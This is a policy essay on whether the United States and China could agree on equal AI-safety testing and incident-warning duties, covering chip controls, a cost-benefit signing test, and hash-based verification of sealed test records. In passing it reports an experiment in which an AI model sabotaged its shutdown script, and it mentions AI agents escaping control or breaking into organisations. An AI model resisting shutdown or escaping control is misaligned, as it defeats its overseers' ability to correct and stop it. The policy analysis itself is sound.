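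A similar point is hard to find in AI. A model that is good enough this year may not be next year, because the systems attacking a network improve along with the ones defending it. If China had to match American AI before it felt safe, Wu's condition would rule out procedures for as long as China trailed.

But China may not need to match it. A network that can take a serious AI-driven attack and recover might be enough, and that depends on backups, monitoring and repair crews as well as on models. The white paper's section on cyberspace lists these among the abilities Beijing is building, along with the means to identify an attacker and to strengthen its "cyber counterbalance ability". An AI industry that sanctions can't shut down might also be enough. In *China's AI Strategy*, the Chinese scholar Di says he considers his country's AI industry more resilient than American companies, which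 he sees as making a costly bet on superintelligence. Neither gives the kind of certainty that missiles on a hidden submarine do.

China's nuclear weapons may be part of the answer, because a country that can retaliate with them is hard to coerce with AI unless AI helps the other side find its missiles or disrupt its chain of command. Jiang, in *Chinese Perspectives on Arms Control and Strategic Stability in Emerging Technologies*, proposes that the two countries consider promising not to attack each other's AI systems in nuclear command and control. Jiang Tianjiao, who also works at Fudan, wants a ban on unmanned craft carrying nuclear weapons as well. Both limits go well beyond testing and warning, but the promise about command and control would reassure China on the point Wu says must come first.

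AI procedures can also reveal less to an enemy than nuclear ones. Chinese strategists fear that nuclear openness would help an enemy find and destroy China's nuclear force, but a statement that Alibaba tested whether a model would assist with biological weapons doesn't help an enemy find anything to attack. A government might discount nuclear accidents because they are rare, whereas companies' AI agents have already broken into other organisations several times this year. According to an article in China-US Focus, many Chinese think that formal cooperation on sensitive technology with a distrusted rival carries more risk than benefit, but AI is changing that calculation because a system that escapes control can cause damage across borders and alliances. The article calls strategic trust unrealistic and recommends limited cooperation on specific risks.

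### Chip controls

Chinese writers complain far less about equal duties than about the wider circumstances, above all American restrictions on chips, which Washington tightened again two days before the Shenzhen summit. An analysis from Fudan University describes American policy as an effort to stay dominant and stop China from catching up. It treats even the licensed sale of some chips as a compromise between wanting Chinese customers and not wanting China to have a stable supply of computing power. It also notes that on 14 May 2026, during Trump's visit to Beijing, Anthropic published an article urging Washington to slow China's AI development. Anthropic is one of the companies most associated with AI safety, so a Chinese official could easily conclude that promoting AI safety and holding China back are the same cause.

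Kimmel's *How Trump and Xi Can Do AI Safety* cites an opinion piece in Chinese state media that accuses the United States of conflating AI safety with a geopolitical blockade. In June 2026, the People's Daily article *AI for good major countries should shoulder their responsibility* backed the new dialogue but also accused American institutions, companies and politicians of smearing Chinese AI and putting up barriers to cooperation.

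Chip controls can also make an equal duty more burdensome for the trailing state. Testing a model thoroughly takes computing power, since testers may run it thousands of times on long tasks. If thorough testing took 2 units of computing power, an American laboratory with 100 units would use 2 per cent of its capacity, while a Chinese one with 20 units would use 10 per cent. These numbers are invented, and for most models the real share is probably small. But the disparity would grow with every new restriction, and Beijing could fairly say that Washington had caused it.

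China's limited access to advanced chips gives it a reason to ask for something in return, but only a weak reason to refuse. It needs warnings about escaped American AI agents whether or not it can buy Nvidia's best chips, and turning the warnings down wouldn't get it any more chips. The stronger argument for refusing is political, because officials who sign a safety agreement while their companies are short of chips may look as though they have accepted the gap. Xiao Qian, who supports the dialogue, holds Washington responsible for this political problem, and warns in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters* that treating China only as a strategic rival narrows the room for cooperation on shared risks.

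### Standards and open-weight models

A more specific fear is that shared testing standards would be used to restrain Chinese open-weight models. A rule triggered by the release of weights would mostly affect Chinese developers, but a shared standard could hurt them even without such a rule. When an American agency reports that a Chinese model is easy to misuse, Beijing can now dismiss the finding as a rival's opinion. It could not do so if it had agreed to the test, and governments and companies in other countries could then cite a poor score as a reason to buy American.

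In late October, a US Department of Energy notice reported an order to remove DeepSeek's products from federal civilian agencies' computer systems, citing supply chain, data security and other risks, according to Global Times' *What does the Wuzhen summit reveal about China-US AI cooperation* (2026). Washington didn't need an agreed standard to issue this order, which suggests that refusing one would protect Chinese companies less than Beijing might hope. Still, Cai asks that AI security not become an "all-purpose justification" for treating open-source models, cloud services and scientific exchange as threats.

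Chinese publications object to being handed finished standards, not to common standards as such. People's Daily's *Making AI new frontier for China-U.S. cooperation* says China is open to working with the United States on a global governance framework and a system of standards. In June, China Daily (2026) quoted an adviser to a US-China relations foundation who wanted the two governments to align their safety standards for advanced models, including models that could affect biological research, critical infrastructure and military decisions.

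China also has more to contribute to joint standards than it did a year ago. Version 3.0 of its AI Safety Governance Framework covers models that improve themselves, deceive their evaluators or break out of test environments, and asks developers to check safety during training, as the analyst Poe Zhao explains in The Indian Express' *Why China's answer to frontier AI risk looks different from America's*. The framework is only guidance, and Zhao notes that it does not give independent evaluators the right to work inside laboratories, a right that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed. But Chinese negotiators could use it to propose their own tests for the dangers that worry American researchers most. According to a column in Jewish World Review, Chinese researchers' monthly output of papers on the safety of advanced AI rose by roughly 60 per cent between June 2025 and April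 2026. The columnist thinks the difficulty now is convincing Chinese officials that AI safety is not a pretext for holding China back.

Negotiators could address part of that fear in the agreement by requiring the same tests for open and closed models and having both sides draft them. They could also agree that neither government will cite the shared tests as grounds for a trade restriction. Beijing would probably value that last promise most, and Washington would lose a tool it has been using.

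## Why might the leading state accept equal procedures, or refuse them?

Washington would give something up by promising never to cite shared tests in a trade dispute, and American writers disagree about whether any agreement with Beijing is worth a concession. Nearly all of them support talks, but they differ on what the talks should lead to and whether an agreement would restrain only the side that keeps its word.

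### Cooperation without a bargain

One American reason to cooperate is that a Chinese accident could hurt Americans. Sheehan argues that the United States gains when Chinese developers get better at safety, whatever Beijing does in return. He also expects information about the other side's testing to reduce the pressure to race, because leaders without it will assume that their rival has sacrificed safety for speed and will be tempted to do the same. Bessent reasoned similarly on 8 September 2026, when he said, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." The Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank, quotes him in *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026), which calls for the two governments to discuss slowing AI development.

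Sheehan thinks the United States could learn from China too. Chinese regulators have run mandatory tests for years without dramatically slowing their companies, and he expects some future breakthroughs in testing could come from Chinese laboratories. He would treat a binding agreement as a bonus, but concedes that parallel efforts may not be enough if the technology becomes much more dangerous.

MacCarthy and Schonander propose a stricter form of parallel action, in which neither government should test its models or hold back a release only because the other has agreed to do so. They would allow a commitment to get in touch between meetings when something urgent happens, which is close to an incident channel. But they say the two sides shouldn't aim even for shared norms. That is hard to reconcile with their praise for the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons, in which two presidents affirmed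 a shared norm that humans must control the decision to use them, even if neither changed his policy to do so.

Under a purely parallel approach, neither side has also made the other a promise. If Beijing quietly stopped testing for biological misuse, Washington could regret it but couldn't say that China had broken its word. An equal procedure would include such a promise, and it would require little extra work from a government that already does the testing.

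Supporters of parallel action agree with their more hawkish critics that Washington shouldn't trade chips for safety. Sheehan thinks that safety work done as a grudging concession won't succeed, and that American officials should walk away if their Chinese counterparts only want to discuss chips. Chris McGuire, a former Biden official, suspects that chips are all they want to discuss. He says the Chinese delegation used the only previous dialogue, in Geneva in 2024, to complain about export controls.

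### Whether to widen the lead first

McGuire's *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, published shortly before the Beijing summit, advised Trump not to seek an agreement yet. MacCarthy and Schonander criticise McGuire for treating the dialogue as a negotiation over limits, but the "modest constraints" on American AI that they quote are part of a later bargain, which he expects only after the United States has pulled much further ahead.

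McGuire put the American lead at eight months in May and thought much tighter export controls could extend it to eighteen or twenty-four. He estimated that China would produce only about 2 per cent as much AI computing power as American firms this year. He argues that a wide and growing gap would make Beijing see American AI as a serious threat and want an agreement that restrained it even slightly. China would also comply, because the United States could use its better models to detect and punish cheating. McGuire rejects letting China catch up, which would rely on its goodwill, and waiting for an AI equivalent of the Cuban Missile Crisis, which would risk disaster.

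He also told Politico that a wider lead would let Washington develop the AI rules it thinks best and then push China to adopt them, according to Domino Theory's *How Chip Export Controls Might Factor Into the U.S.-China AI Safety Dialogue*. Cai, the Fudan scholar, was rejecting that sort of arrangement when she ruled out frameworks defined by the United States alone.

In the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*, McGuire uses history to support his plan. He finds no case in which two unequal states agreed to restrict a strategically critical technology unless either the trailing state had already given up the race, or the deal preserved the leader's overall advantage and left the trailing state free to develop. His best example is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States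 846. According to McGuire, Mikhail Gorbachev signed it because he had concluded that his country could no longer afford the competition.

This history is mostly about limits on weapons. The 1963 hotline, which McGuire mentions in his May article, restricted no weapons, and the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to it when the Soviet arsenal was far smaller than the American one. His rule is therefore a good reason to doubt that China will accept a ceiling on its models, but it gives hardly any reason to doubt that China will accept a duty to warn.

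McGuire's plan for reaching a ceiling is also open to dispute. Sebastian Mallaby, his colleague at the Council on Foreign Relations, argues that the chip controls have failed, according to The Wire China's *Sebastian Mallaby on Why the U.S. and China Need to Talk Seriously* (2026). Simon Goldstein and Salib (2026), in *How to Make an AI Deal With China*, think China will never accept a deal to slow AI that leaves it permanently in second place. If they are right, Beijing might also refuse the later bargain McGuire hopes for, because it is meant to preserve the American lead.

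Waiting is also risky. McGuire writes that AI's hacking ability doubles every four months. At that rate, if tighter controls took a year to produce the gap he wants, models would be eight times as capable at hacking by then, and states would have had no agreed way to explain the accidents that happened during that year. He accepts a narrow dialogue in the meantime, so a warning channel is compatible with his plan, though he would expect little from it.

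McGuire had called nuclear weapons "a class of one", the only military field in which both countries would give up the advantages of AI. The human-involvement promise that Bessent reported in November is roughly what McGuire would have predicted, despite first appearing to contradict him, because its wording is so loose that neither military would have to give up anything.

### Two warnings against signing

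The R Street Institute advises talking but signing nothing, and cites two historical cases. Japan announced its withdrawal from the Washington Naval Treaty in 1934 and began building freely, after the other signatories had spent a decade designing their fleets around the limits. The Soviet Union stayed in the Biological Weapons Convention of 1972 and secretly built one of the largest biological weapons programmes in history. In both cases the parties that kept to the treaty lost ground, and compliance is harder to check for AI because it is harder to count than battleships.

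Both treaties restricted what a state could have, so a navy that kept to its tonnage had fewer battleships when Japan withdrew. But a laboratory that kept a promise to test would have the same models and know more about them. If China secretly skipped its tests, it would gain a few weeks and some computing time. The leading state's loss from being cheated would therefore be about as small as the burden of testing, apart from any harm done by an untested Chinese model, which could also happen without an agreement.

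The R Street Institute supports crisis channels and a search for consensus on military AI because neither would constrain American development. It would still refuse a formal text, fearing that signing one would lead to signing others.

Dodge and Hochberg (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would Be a Disastrous Mistake*, object to AI arms control as a whole. Michaela Dodge works at the National Institute for Public Policy, a hawkish American think tank, and Michael Hochberg is a physicist who has founded semiconductor companies. They think China favours AI arms control because it intends to cheat and knows that American courts will make American companies obey, and because rules that slow everyone help the country that is behind. They consider verification nearly impossible, since the same model can write a legal brief and a phishing campaign. (They note that Anthropic's Claude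 drafted most of the part of the article containing this argument, from a conversation with one of them.) They want Washington to act alone, by denying China chips, chipmaking tools, cloud access and talent.

Their legal argument applies better to trade agreements than to testing. No federal statute makes American AI companies test their models, although an Illinois law will require independent audits of the most advanced ones from January 2028, according to the Center for American Progress. Chinese regulators can already block a public service that hasn't passed an assessment. But the Communist Party could secretly exempt a favoured laboratory and no Chinese court would object, so their doubt about Chinese compliance still holds.

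The importance of the claim that rules slow the leader depends on how much they slow it. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that safety rules affect the race so little that even the direction of the effect is uncertain. That seems right for a test that takes a few weeks and runs alongside other preparations, but less so for a requirement that delays every release of a strong model by months.

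Denying China chips also gives Americans no warning of Chinese accidents. Dodge and Hochberg describe smuggled chips and Chinese organisations that sought restricted chips through cloud services, so they expect China to keep building strong models unless enforcement improves greatly. They also cite a 2025 experiment by Palisade Research, in which an OpenAI model sabotaged its shutdown script in 79 of 100 runs, and in 7 of 100 even when told to allow the shutdown. If models behave like this, Washington has an interest in hearing about it from Beijing. But Dodge's objection may not depend on AI. The foreword to Dodge (2026), in *Enduring Arms Control Myths*, credits her with showing that arms control has repeatedly disadvantaged the United States over a century.

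### The transparency-security trade-off

A state could remove suspicion of cheating by letting the other side look, so suspicion alone can't fully explain why agreements are scarce. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) examines why states seldom do this, even though arms races cost them so much. In its model, one state could secretly build weapons, and the other could respond by attacking or by building its own. A deal would spare both the expense, but the watching state must be likely enough to catch cheating, and what it learns must not give it too great a military advantage. Inspectors who can confirm that a base holds no banned missiles may also learn how to attack the base.

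Inspection can make cheating more likely to come to light. In the model, cheating comes to light if the secret programme succeeds, since the new weapons are then obvious, or if the other side detects it earlier. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that a secret programme has a 10 per cent chance of success each year, and spies would notice an unfinished one 20 per cent of the time. The chance that cheating comes to light within the year is 0.1 + (0.9 × 0.2), or 28 per cent. If inspectors would notice an unfinished programme 70 per cent of the time, the chance rises to 73 per cent.

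Suppose cheating offers a net gain of 28, and a state caught cheating loses the benefits of the deal. If only spies are watching, the deal must be worth at least 100 to keep the state honest. With inspectors, it needs to be worth only about 38. Inspection therefore makes many more deals workable, provided it doesn't endanger the state that admits the inspectors.

Coe and Vaynman argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections after the Gulf War because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it had something to hide. Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to be sure Germany was weak, while Britain resisted them because it feared exposing its own weakness. The agreements that succeeded mostly covered things each side could observe for itself, such as battleships under construction.

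AI falls on the difficult side of this line because civilian and military work can share the same buildings. Vaynman and Volpe's *Dual Use Deception* (2023) examines how such overlap affects cooperation. Daley's *Proving the Negative* (2026) uses their comparison of missile silos, which are easy to identify from above, with a fermenter that might produce beer, vaccines or biological weapons. A data centre is as easy to spot as a silo, but like the fermenter it has many possible uses. An inspector checking one training run could also learn how quickly the country can mobilise its chips, where its bottlenecks are and how a leading laboratory organises its work.

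Daley adds that the loss can grow after the inspection, because the other side may store harmless-looking records and analyse them later with better AI. Procedural reciprocity avoids most of this loss because it gives up most of the proof that inspection would provide.

A leading state may refuse even an agreement that only requires it to give warning. Daley considers an agreement under which each state declares its large training runs in advance and lets the other monitor them, without any limit on their size. Both sides would benefit if each expects any lead it has to be temporary, since neither wants to be surprised. But if a large enough lead becomes permanent and decisive, the leader would have no incentive to take part, because the warning would give its rival time to respond.

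Bessent has said that the United States could talk about AI safety because it was ahead, a remark the Institute for Peace & Diplomacy (2026) called honest about the power dynamics. A confident leader loses little by talking but may lose a lot by revealing to its rival what it is about to develop. Such a leader can more easily give notice of an incident than of a training run, because an incident notice usually concerns something that has already happened.

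### A test for signing

These arguments are about the same few quantities, so a simple test can put them together. A state should sign an agreement, and keep it, if

qB − C − S > 0

Here B is what the state gains if the other side complies, and q is the chance that it will. C is the cost of complying, such as staff, computing power and delayed releases. S is the loss from what compliance reveals. B and C include only what changes because of the agreement, so tests the other side would run anyway don't count toward B.

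The table applies the test to two versions of a testing agreement. In one, each side reports only that it carried out the procedure. In the other, each side also hands over its results. The numbers are invented, and the units are meaningful only for comparison.

| | q | B | C | S | qB − C − S |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leading state, procedure only | 0.5 | 6 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Trailing state, procedure only | 0.8 | 8 | 2 | 1 | 3.4 |
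| Leading state, results disclosed | 0.9 | 6 | 1 | 5 | −0.6 |
| Trailing state, results disclosed | 0.9 | 8 | 2 | 6 | −0.8 |

The trailing state has a higher B because the leader's models can do more damage if something goes wrong. Its C is also higher because the same tests use more of its scarce chips. It starts with a higher q because American companies and newspapers publish so much that Beijing would have a fair chance of noticing if Washington defaulted. Disclosure raises q for both sides, but it gives away the leader's secrets and exposes the trailing state's weaknesses.

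With these numbers, both states sign the procedure and refuse disclosure. More proof is worthwhile only if the rise in q, multiplied by B, exceeds the rise in S. For the leader, disclosure raises q by 0.4, which is worth 2.4, but raises S by 4. The trailing state gains only 0.8, because it already trusted the leader fairly well, and loses 5.

An intermediate version might suit the leader better than either. If both sides explained their methods but kept their scores secret, and this raised the leader's q to 0.7 and its S to 1.5, the leader's result would improve from 1 to 1.7. If the same change raised the trailing state's q to 0.85 and its S to 1.5, that state's result would fall from 3.4 to 3.3. It would still sign, but it would have no reason to ask for the extra openness.

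#### How much trust the leader needs

The leader's answer depends heavily on q, its estimate of the chance that China will comply. With B at 6 and total costs of 2, the leader breaks even when 6q = 2, so it should leave the agreement if q falls below one third. The trailing state's threshold is slightly higher, at three eighths, but its estimate of compliance starts much further above its threshold than the leader's does.

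There is little evidence for estimating q. The Korea Times' *The art of not making an AI safety deal with China* (2026) cites a count by the research group Concordia AI, which found that only five of ten leading Chinese developers reported safety test results alongside any release in the past year. The count covers only published results, so it may understate how many companies test. It is also weak evidence of what they would do if their government had made a promise to Washington.

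The outlook may be worse for warnings. In the Trivium China podcast *China Isn't Ignoring AI risk. It's rejecting America's Version of It*, the analyst Kendra Schaefer discusses what Beijing would do after a major AI incident, and its handling of COVID-19 suggests that it would not share what had happened. An American official who took this to mean q = 0.25 would get 1.5 − 2 = −0.5 and refuse. But q could also differ between incidents, since Beijing would have a strong motive to warn others when silence might look like an attack.

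### How the gap changes the answer

The size of the lead affects the test mainly through B. A rival with much weaker models can do less harm by accident, so the leader gains less from the rival's caution. The next table changes only the gap and holds the leader's other numbers at q = 0.5, C = 1 and S = 1.

| Gap | B for the leader | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Almost none | 8 | 2 |
| As in the first example | 6 | 1 |
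| Wider | 4 | 0 |
| Very wide | 3 | −0.5 |

A leader could sign an agreement when its rival is a few months behind and refuse the same text when the rival is two years behind. Open-weight releases make the leader's interest in signing fall more slowly as the gap grows, because criminals can use a model that is well short of the best. The open-weight Kimi K3, for instance, was only about six months behind American models in cyber ability, according to McGuire's *The Latest in U.S.-China AI Competition*, published by the Council on Foreign Relations.

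Daley's leader, by contrast, expects its lead to last, so every hint it gives away threatens a permanent advantage. Its B may still be 6, but if S rises from 1 to 3, the result falls from 1 to −1.

A leader that isn't sure of staying ahead has a reason to accept equal procedures. Suppose it sees a 25 per cent chance that it will trail for most of the agreement's life. Its expected result is then (0.75 × 1) + (0.25 × 3.4), or 1.6, which is better than the 1 it would expect if it assumed it would always lead.

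Under McGuire's strategy, a much wider lead lowers B to 3, but fear of American retaliation might raise q. Washington would then gain from signing only if q were above two thirds. At a q of 0.8 it would gain 0.4, less than it can gain now. McGuire would answer that he wants limits on dangerous Chinese models, not merely tests, and that limits would be worth far more than 3. That is a fair reply if a wide lead would bring Beijing to accept limits, but that claim has the least evidence of any part of his plan.

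### Relative gains

Under the procedure-only agreement, the leader gains 1 and its rival gains 3.4. Many strategists would call this a bad deal for the leader, because in a rivalry they care how much a state gains compared with its competitor. Dodge and Hochberg expect China to join an AI agreement only if it believes it will gain a comparative advantage. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* traces a milder form of the problem to the strategist Thomas Schelling, who saw a trade-off between the shared benefits of cooperation and each side's wish for the best position.

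The test can include this objection by subtracting k times the difference between the rival's gain and the state's own, where k is the weight that the state puts on falling behind. The leader's result becomes 1 − 2.4k. If k is 0.2, the result is 0.52 and the leader signs. If k is 0.5, the result is −0.2 and it refuses. Above a k of about 0.42, the leader would turn down an agreement that makes it safer.

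Coe and Vaynman doubt that a belief in superiority is enough to prevent agreements. They argue that even a government that holds this belief ought to welcome a deal that preserves its lead for less money. This argument doesn't cover deals that narrow the lead, which a hawk could still oppose.

A better reply for AI is that much of what the trailing state gains doesn't make it more powerful. China's models don't become stronger because American agents cause fewer accidents there. Only the costs and the leaked information affect the competition directly. In the first table these total 2 for the leader and 3 for the trailing state, so by that measure the agreement slightly widens the gap. The result would reverse if the duty applied only above a fixed level of ability that only American models had reached, since the leader would then bear almost all the costs.

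Sharing methods is a harder case, so Sheehan would share only techniques that add far more safety than capability. The Center for American Progress goes further and wants both countries to publish their research on keeping AI models under human control. It argues that this could benefit the United States even if China published nothing, because Chinese developers might put the research into models that people use everywhere. B in the test would then be positive without any Chinese promise. AI Frontiers' *America First Meets Safety First* similarly recommends pursuing the American lead while reducing shared catastrophic risks.

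### Easy promises and shallow agreements

The signing test favours agreements that require little, a problem that political scientists noticed with treaties in the 1990s. Legal scholars such as Abram and Antonia Chayes had found that states usually keep their treaties without much threat of punishment. Downs, Rocke and Barsoom (1996), in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News for Cooperation?*, replied that states mostly choose to make treaties they would find easy to keep.

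They compare this to a school board member who counts mistakes at concerts in her own district, which cut three quarters of its orchestra rehearsals, and in a rival district that cut none. She finds few mistakes in either and concludes that rehearsals don't matter. But the orchestras in her district may have chosen easier music, such as Haydn instead of Mahler.

Downs and colleagues define the depth of an agreement as how far it makes states depart from what they would have done without it. They use a model of tariffs to show why deeper agreements need stronger enforcement. Two countries start with tariffs of 100 per cent, and each would gain by cheating on a deal to cut them. As the agreed cut gets larger, the temptation to cheat grows faster than the benefits of the deal, so longer punishments are needed. A 5 per cent cut holds if the injured side would respond to cheating by ending cooperation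 for two periods. No cut above about 37 per cent would hold, even if the injured side would end cooperation forever.

A promise to test would be fairly shallow today. Large American laboratories already let the government test their models, and the Center for American Progress describes the administration's unpublished framework as effectively a secret licensing system. China already requires security assessments for public services. According to Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle*, it is also moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed and available only to approved users. If both governments would run the same tests anyway, B and C are close to zero, and so is the value of signing.

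The agreement gets deeper if it requires Beijing to test for biological misuse as strictly as for political content, or requires Washington to mandate tests that are now voluntary. It gets deeper still if a government must delay a release after an alarming result. Suppose the delay raises the leader's C from 1 to 4 and its B from 6 to 12. With q at 0.5 and S at 1, qB − C − S equals 1 both without the delay (3 − 1 − 1) and with it (6 − 4 − 1), so signing looks no harder.

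Keeping the promise is much harder, though. Under the shallow version, a leader that secretly skipped its duty for a year would save 1 and lose 1 for each year that the other side suspended the agreement in response. If discovery were certain, a one-year suspension would cancel the saving. Under the deeper version, skipping the duty saves 4, so the suspension would have to last four years. If the other side had only a one-in-four chance of noticing, the suspension would have to last four years under the shallow version and 16 under the deeper one.

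It is also unclear what either side would suspend in retaliation. If Beijing stopped sending warnings, Washington could stop too, but American officials would still want Beijing to know when an escaped AI agent wasn't an attack. The harsher punishments involve chip exports, which Sheehan, MacCarthy and Schonander, and McGuire all want to keep out of the talks.

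## How could either side tell that a promise is kept if results stay secret?

How long a suspension must last depends on how likely the other side is to notice a breach. Washington and Beijing could make breaches easier to notice without showing each other any test scores, but researchers have paid more attention to verifying limits on chips and training. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026), a survey of these methods, assumes that each country enforces the rules properly at home, but it leaves open how the United States and China would check this about each other. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) proposes six layers of checks that make up for one another's weak points, but these too are for rules on large-scale development and deployment.

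A duty to test is in one respect easier to check than a limit, because a test leaves records that a state can use to show it took place. A state that has promised not to train a model above a certain size must convince its rival that no such training happened anywhere on its territory. A promise to warn is as hard to check as a limit, because the rival wants to know whether any incident went unreported.

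### Statements, rules and conversations

The simplest evidence is a public statement such as "we test our most capable models before release". It reveals no results, and a government can make it without testing anything. But journalists and other governments can compare its wording with whatever comes out later, which they can't do with the unwritten November promise on human involvement.

Published rules and named bodies are better evidence that a promise is being kept, because an embassy can read the regulation, look up the agency's budget and ask companies whether anyone has come to test their models. These rules and bodies also reveal a government's priorities and sometimes more, which is why Washington classifies its cyber benchmark. But a government can create an office that does very little, and foreign officials can't tell this from an organisation chart.

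Expert talks are harder to fake. Sheehan hopes to build confidence in the other side's understanding of the technology and its risks, not in its intentions. For example, an American tester could ask how many attempts a model gets at each task, or what the Chinese team does when a model seems to recognise that it is being tested. Someone who has done the work will have detailed answers and probably some complaints, while someone who has only read the policy will soon run out of things to say.

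The talks show what a country's experts know, but not whether its companies listen to them. Beijing could send its best researchers to every meeting while a laboratory in Hangzhou skipped its tests. The method also requires experts on both sides, and the Geneva talks lacked them. Camp and Bachman (2025), in *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance*, recommend bringing more scientists into unofficial and semi-official dialogues. They work at Sandia, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, and suggest that its Cooperative Monitoring Center help run these dialogues.

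### Public model reports

Many AI companies publish a report with each new model that describes some of the tests and gives scores. The company decides what to include, but the report still reveals more than procedural reciprocity would require of a state. Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *What information should AI evaluators share?* advises evaluators to share enough for others to understand and trust the results. A government that keeps its scores secret can't fully follow that advice.

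Even a detailed report may describe a different model from the one customers use, because a company could test one version and release another, or change the model a month later. *Silent Updates* (2026) examined nine AI providers and found that public documents and ordinary access were generally not enough to confirm that the evaluated model was the one being served, a problem it calls "transparency without verifiability".

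Reports can also be long without being informative. Stanford CRFM scores companies on how much they disclose, and its *Google Transparency Report* gives Google 0 for explaining how it acquires training data. Google wrote a paragraph in which it listed kinds of data and said it used "most of these industry methods", but it did not state which methods it used in the way the question required.

### A sealed record

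A state could instead write everything down, keep the record at home, and give its rival something that would expose any later change to the record. Suppose a Chinese laboratory finishes testing a model in March. Its record might contain the following.

| Entry | What an examiner could check later |
|---|---|
| A fingerprint of the model file | Whether the laboratory tested the same model that it released |
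| Names of the testers, and dates | Whether those people worked there and had time to do the tests |
| The tasks and the scoring program | Whether the tests covered the dangers that the agreement lists |
| The model's complete answers | Whether the model gives similar answers when someone runs a sample again |
| The scores, and the signed decision to release | Whether the scores match the answers, and who took responsibility |

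The fingerprint comes from a cryptographic hash function, a public procedure that turns a file of any size into a short string. The widely used SHA-256 produces 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and changing a single comma gives a completely different one. Nobody knows a practical way to recover the file from its string or to construct a second file with the same string.

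Beijing would send Washington the record's 64-character fingerprint and keep the record itself. If a dispute arose two years later, Beijing would produce the record and the examiners would run it through the same function that made the fingerprint. If the result matched the fingerprint, nobody had altered the record since Washington received the fingerprint.

The record needs one more ingredient. If Washington could guess everything in it except a single score between 0 and 100, it could compute the fingerprints of all 101 possible versions and see which one matched. Beijing prevents this by adding a long random number, n, to the record, R, before computing the fingerprint:

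F = H(R, n)

With 256 random bits there are about 10⁷⁷ possible values of n, far too many to try.

#### What the fingerprint proves

The fingerprint's arrival in Washington proves that the record existed by that day, but not that the test was any good or even took place. The function can produce a fingerprint just as easily from a record of months of careful testing, fifty trivial questions, or invented results.

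Washington could make results harder to invent by helping to select the test tasks. The laboratory would first submit fingerprints of the model and of a bank of 5,000 tasks. Washington would then send a random number that selected 200 of those tasks. The laboratory could no longer pick the tasks on which its model looked harmless, and it couldn't prepare the answers in advance without preparing all 5,000. Washington would still not know what the tasks were, so it wouldn't notice a bank full of easy ones until someone opened the record.

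A dishonest state could also submit two records for the same model, one clean and one alarming, and open whichever suited it. Numbering the records and allowing only one per model would prevent this. A state could claim to have lost a record, so the agreement would have to treat a missing record as a breach.

For open-weight models, part of the check can be done without a dispute. If Beijing hands over the fingerprint of the model file separately, Washington can download the published weights, compute their fingerprint and compare the two. The laboratory would have to fingerprint the exact files it publishes, since converting them to another format changes the fingerprint. Beijing can't do the same for a closed American model, because the weights never leave the company.

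#### What it leaks, and who opens it

The arrival of a fingerprint suggests that a laboratory has a new model nearly ready, and Daley warns that a series of such reports could reveal the rhythm of the laboratory's experiments. To hide that rhythm, Beijing could compute a fingerprint of each record, combine the fingerprints in pairs, compute a fingerprint of each pair, and repeat until one was left. It would send that one on the first of every month, whether or not anyone had run a test. To open one record out of 1,000, it would hand over that record and ten of the earlier fingerprints, and the other 999 records would stay closed. The monthly message would also give the incident channel's staff some of the routine traffic that the channel's advocates want.

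Opening a record would show the examiners everything in it, including the scores. In *AI Verification*, Ben Harack (2026) of the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative describes a way to avoid this. Both sides would oversee a secure neutral data centre, and the state under examination would bring its records there. Fingerprints would confirm that the records were the originals, and a program that both sides had inspected would release only the verdict. The examiner's questions may need protection too, because a test for biological weapons knowledge contains some of that knowledge.

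Each government would distrust the other's chips in such a place. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* suggests running the same computation on several kinds of hardware, disconnecting the machines from outside networks and wiping their memory afterwards. Harack expects a full verification system to take a few years of research, engineering and policymaking.

A zero-knowledge proof is a mathematical method of convincing someone that a statement about hidden data is true while revealing nothing else, so the record would stay closed. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) notes that earlier results limit how far an examiner can quickly check some AI computations, even when there are no secrets to protect. The method also needs an exact statement, so it might work for "the score was below 20" but not for "the testers tried hard."

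#### Opening records at random

If records stay sealed until a dispute, a state that expects no dispute can be careless. *Verifying AI Compute by Bounding Unexplained Information Exfiltration* deals with a similar problem by having the examiner store fingerprints of a data centre's encrypted traffic and challenge randomly chosen items. A small sample can be enough. If 10 per cent of a very large number of items are false, opening 20 at random finds at least one false item about 88 per cent of the time.

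There would be far fewer test records. If China tested 12 models a year and faked one record, Washington would have only a one-in-four chance of finding it by opening three, the same chance that required a four-year suspension under a shallow agreement. Opening six would raise the chance to a half and cut the suspension to two years, but Washington would then see the records of half of China's tests.

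The same method could help with promises to warn. Each government could file a monthly fingerprint of its log of AI incidents. If the Australian portal in last summer's OpenAI case had been Chinese, and Washington had kept such a log, Beijing could have asked to see the entries for June, July and August. Those would show whether American officials had known and kept quiet or had learned of the intrusion only in September. The method would still miss any incident that was never logged.

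### Separating the signal from the secret

Daley calls the general requirement filterability. The agreement must make the fact of compliance technically and institutionally separable from the information around it, so an inspector's promise to ignore what he sees is not enough. The inspected state must also be able to check what the other side collected, kept and passed on.

The 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles banned the Soviet SS-20 but not the SS-25, which looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (2026) recounts how experts built equipment to tell them apart by the pattern of neutrons they gave off, which differed because the SS-20 carried three warheads and the SS-25 one. The paper points out that AI has no comparable way to detect a harmful outcome in advance. Checking that a procedure was followed is easier, since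 the inspector needs to know only whether the test took place.

Even yes-or-no answers can reveal a secret result if an inspector asks enough questions. Seven well-chosen questions like "Was the score above 50?" are enough to find any whole-number score from 0 to 100. An agreement would therefore have to limit the number of questions as well as their form. It would also have to assume that the inspector has other information, because intelligence agencies can combine a "yes" with satellite pictures and data on electricity use and hiring.

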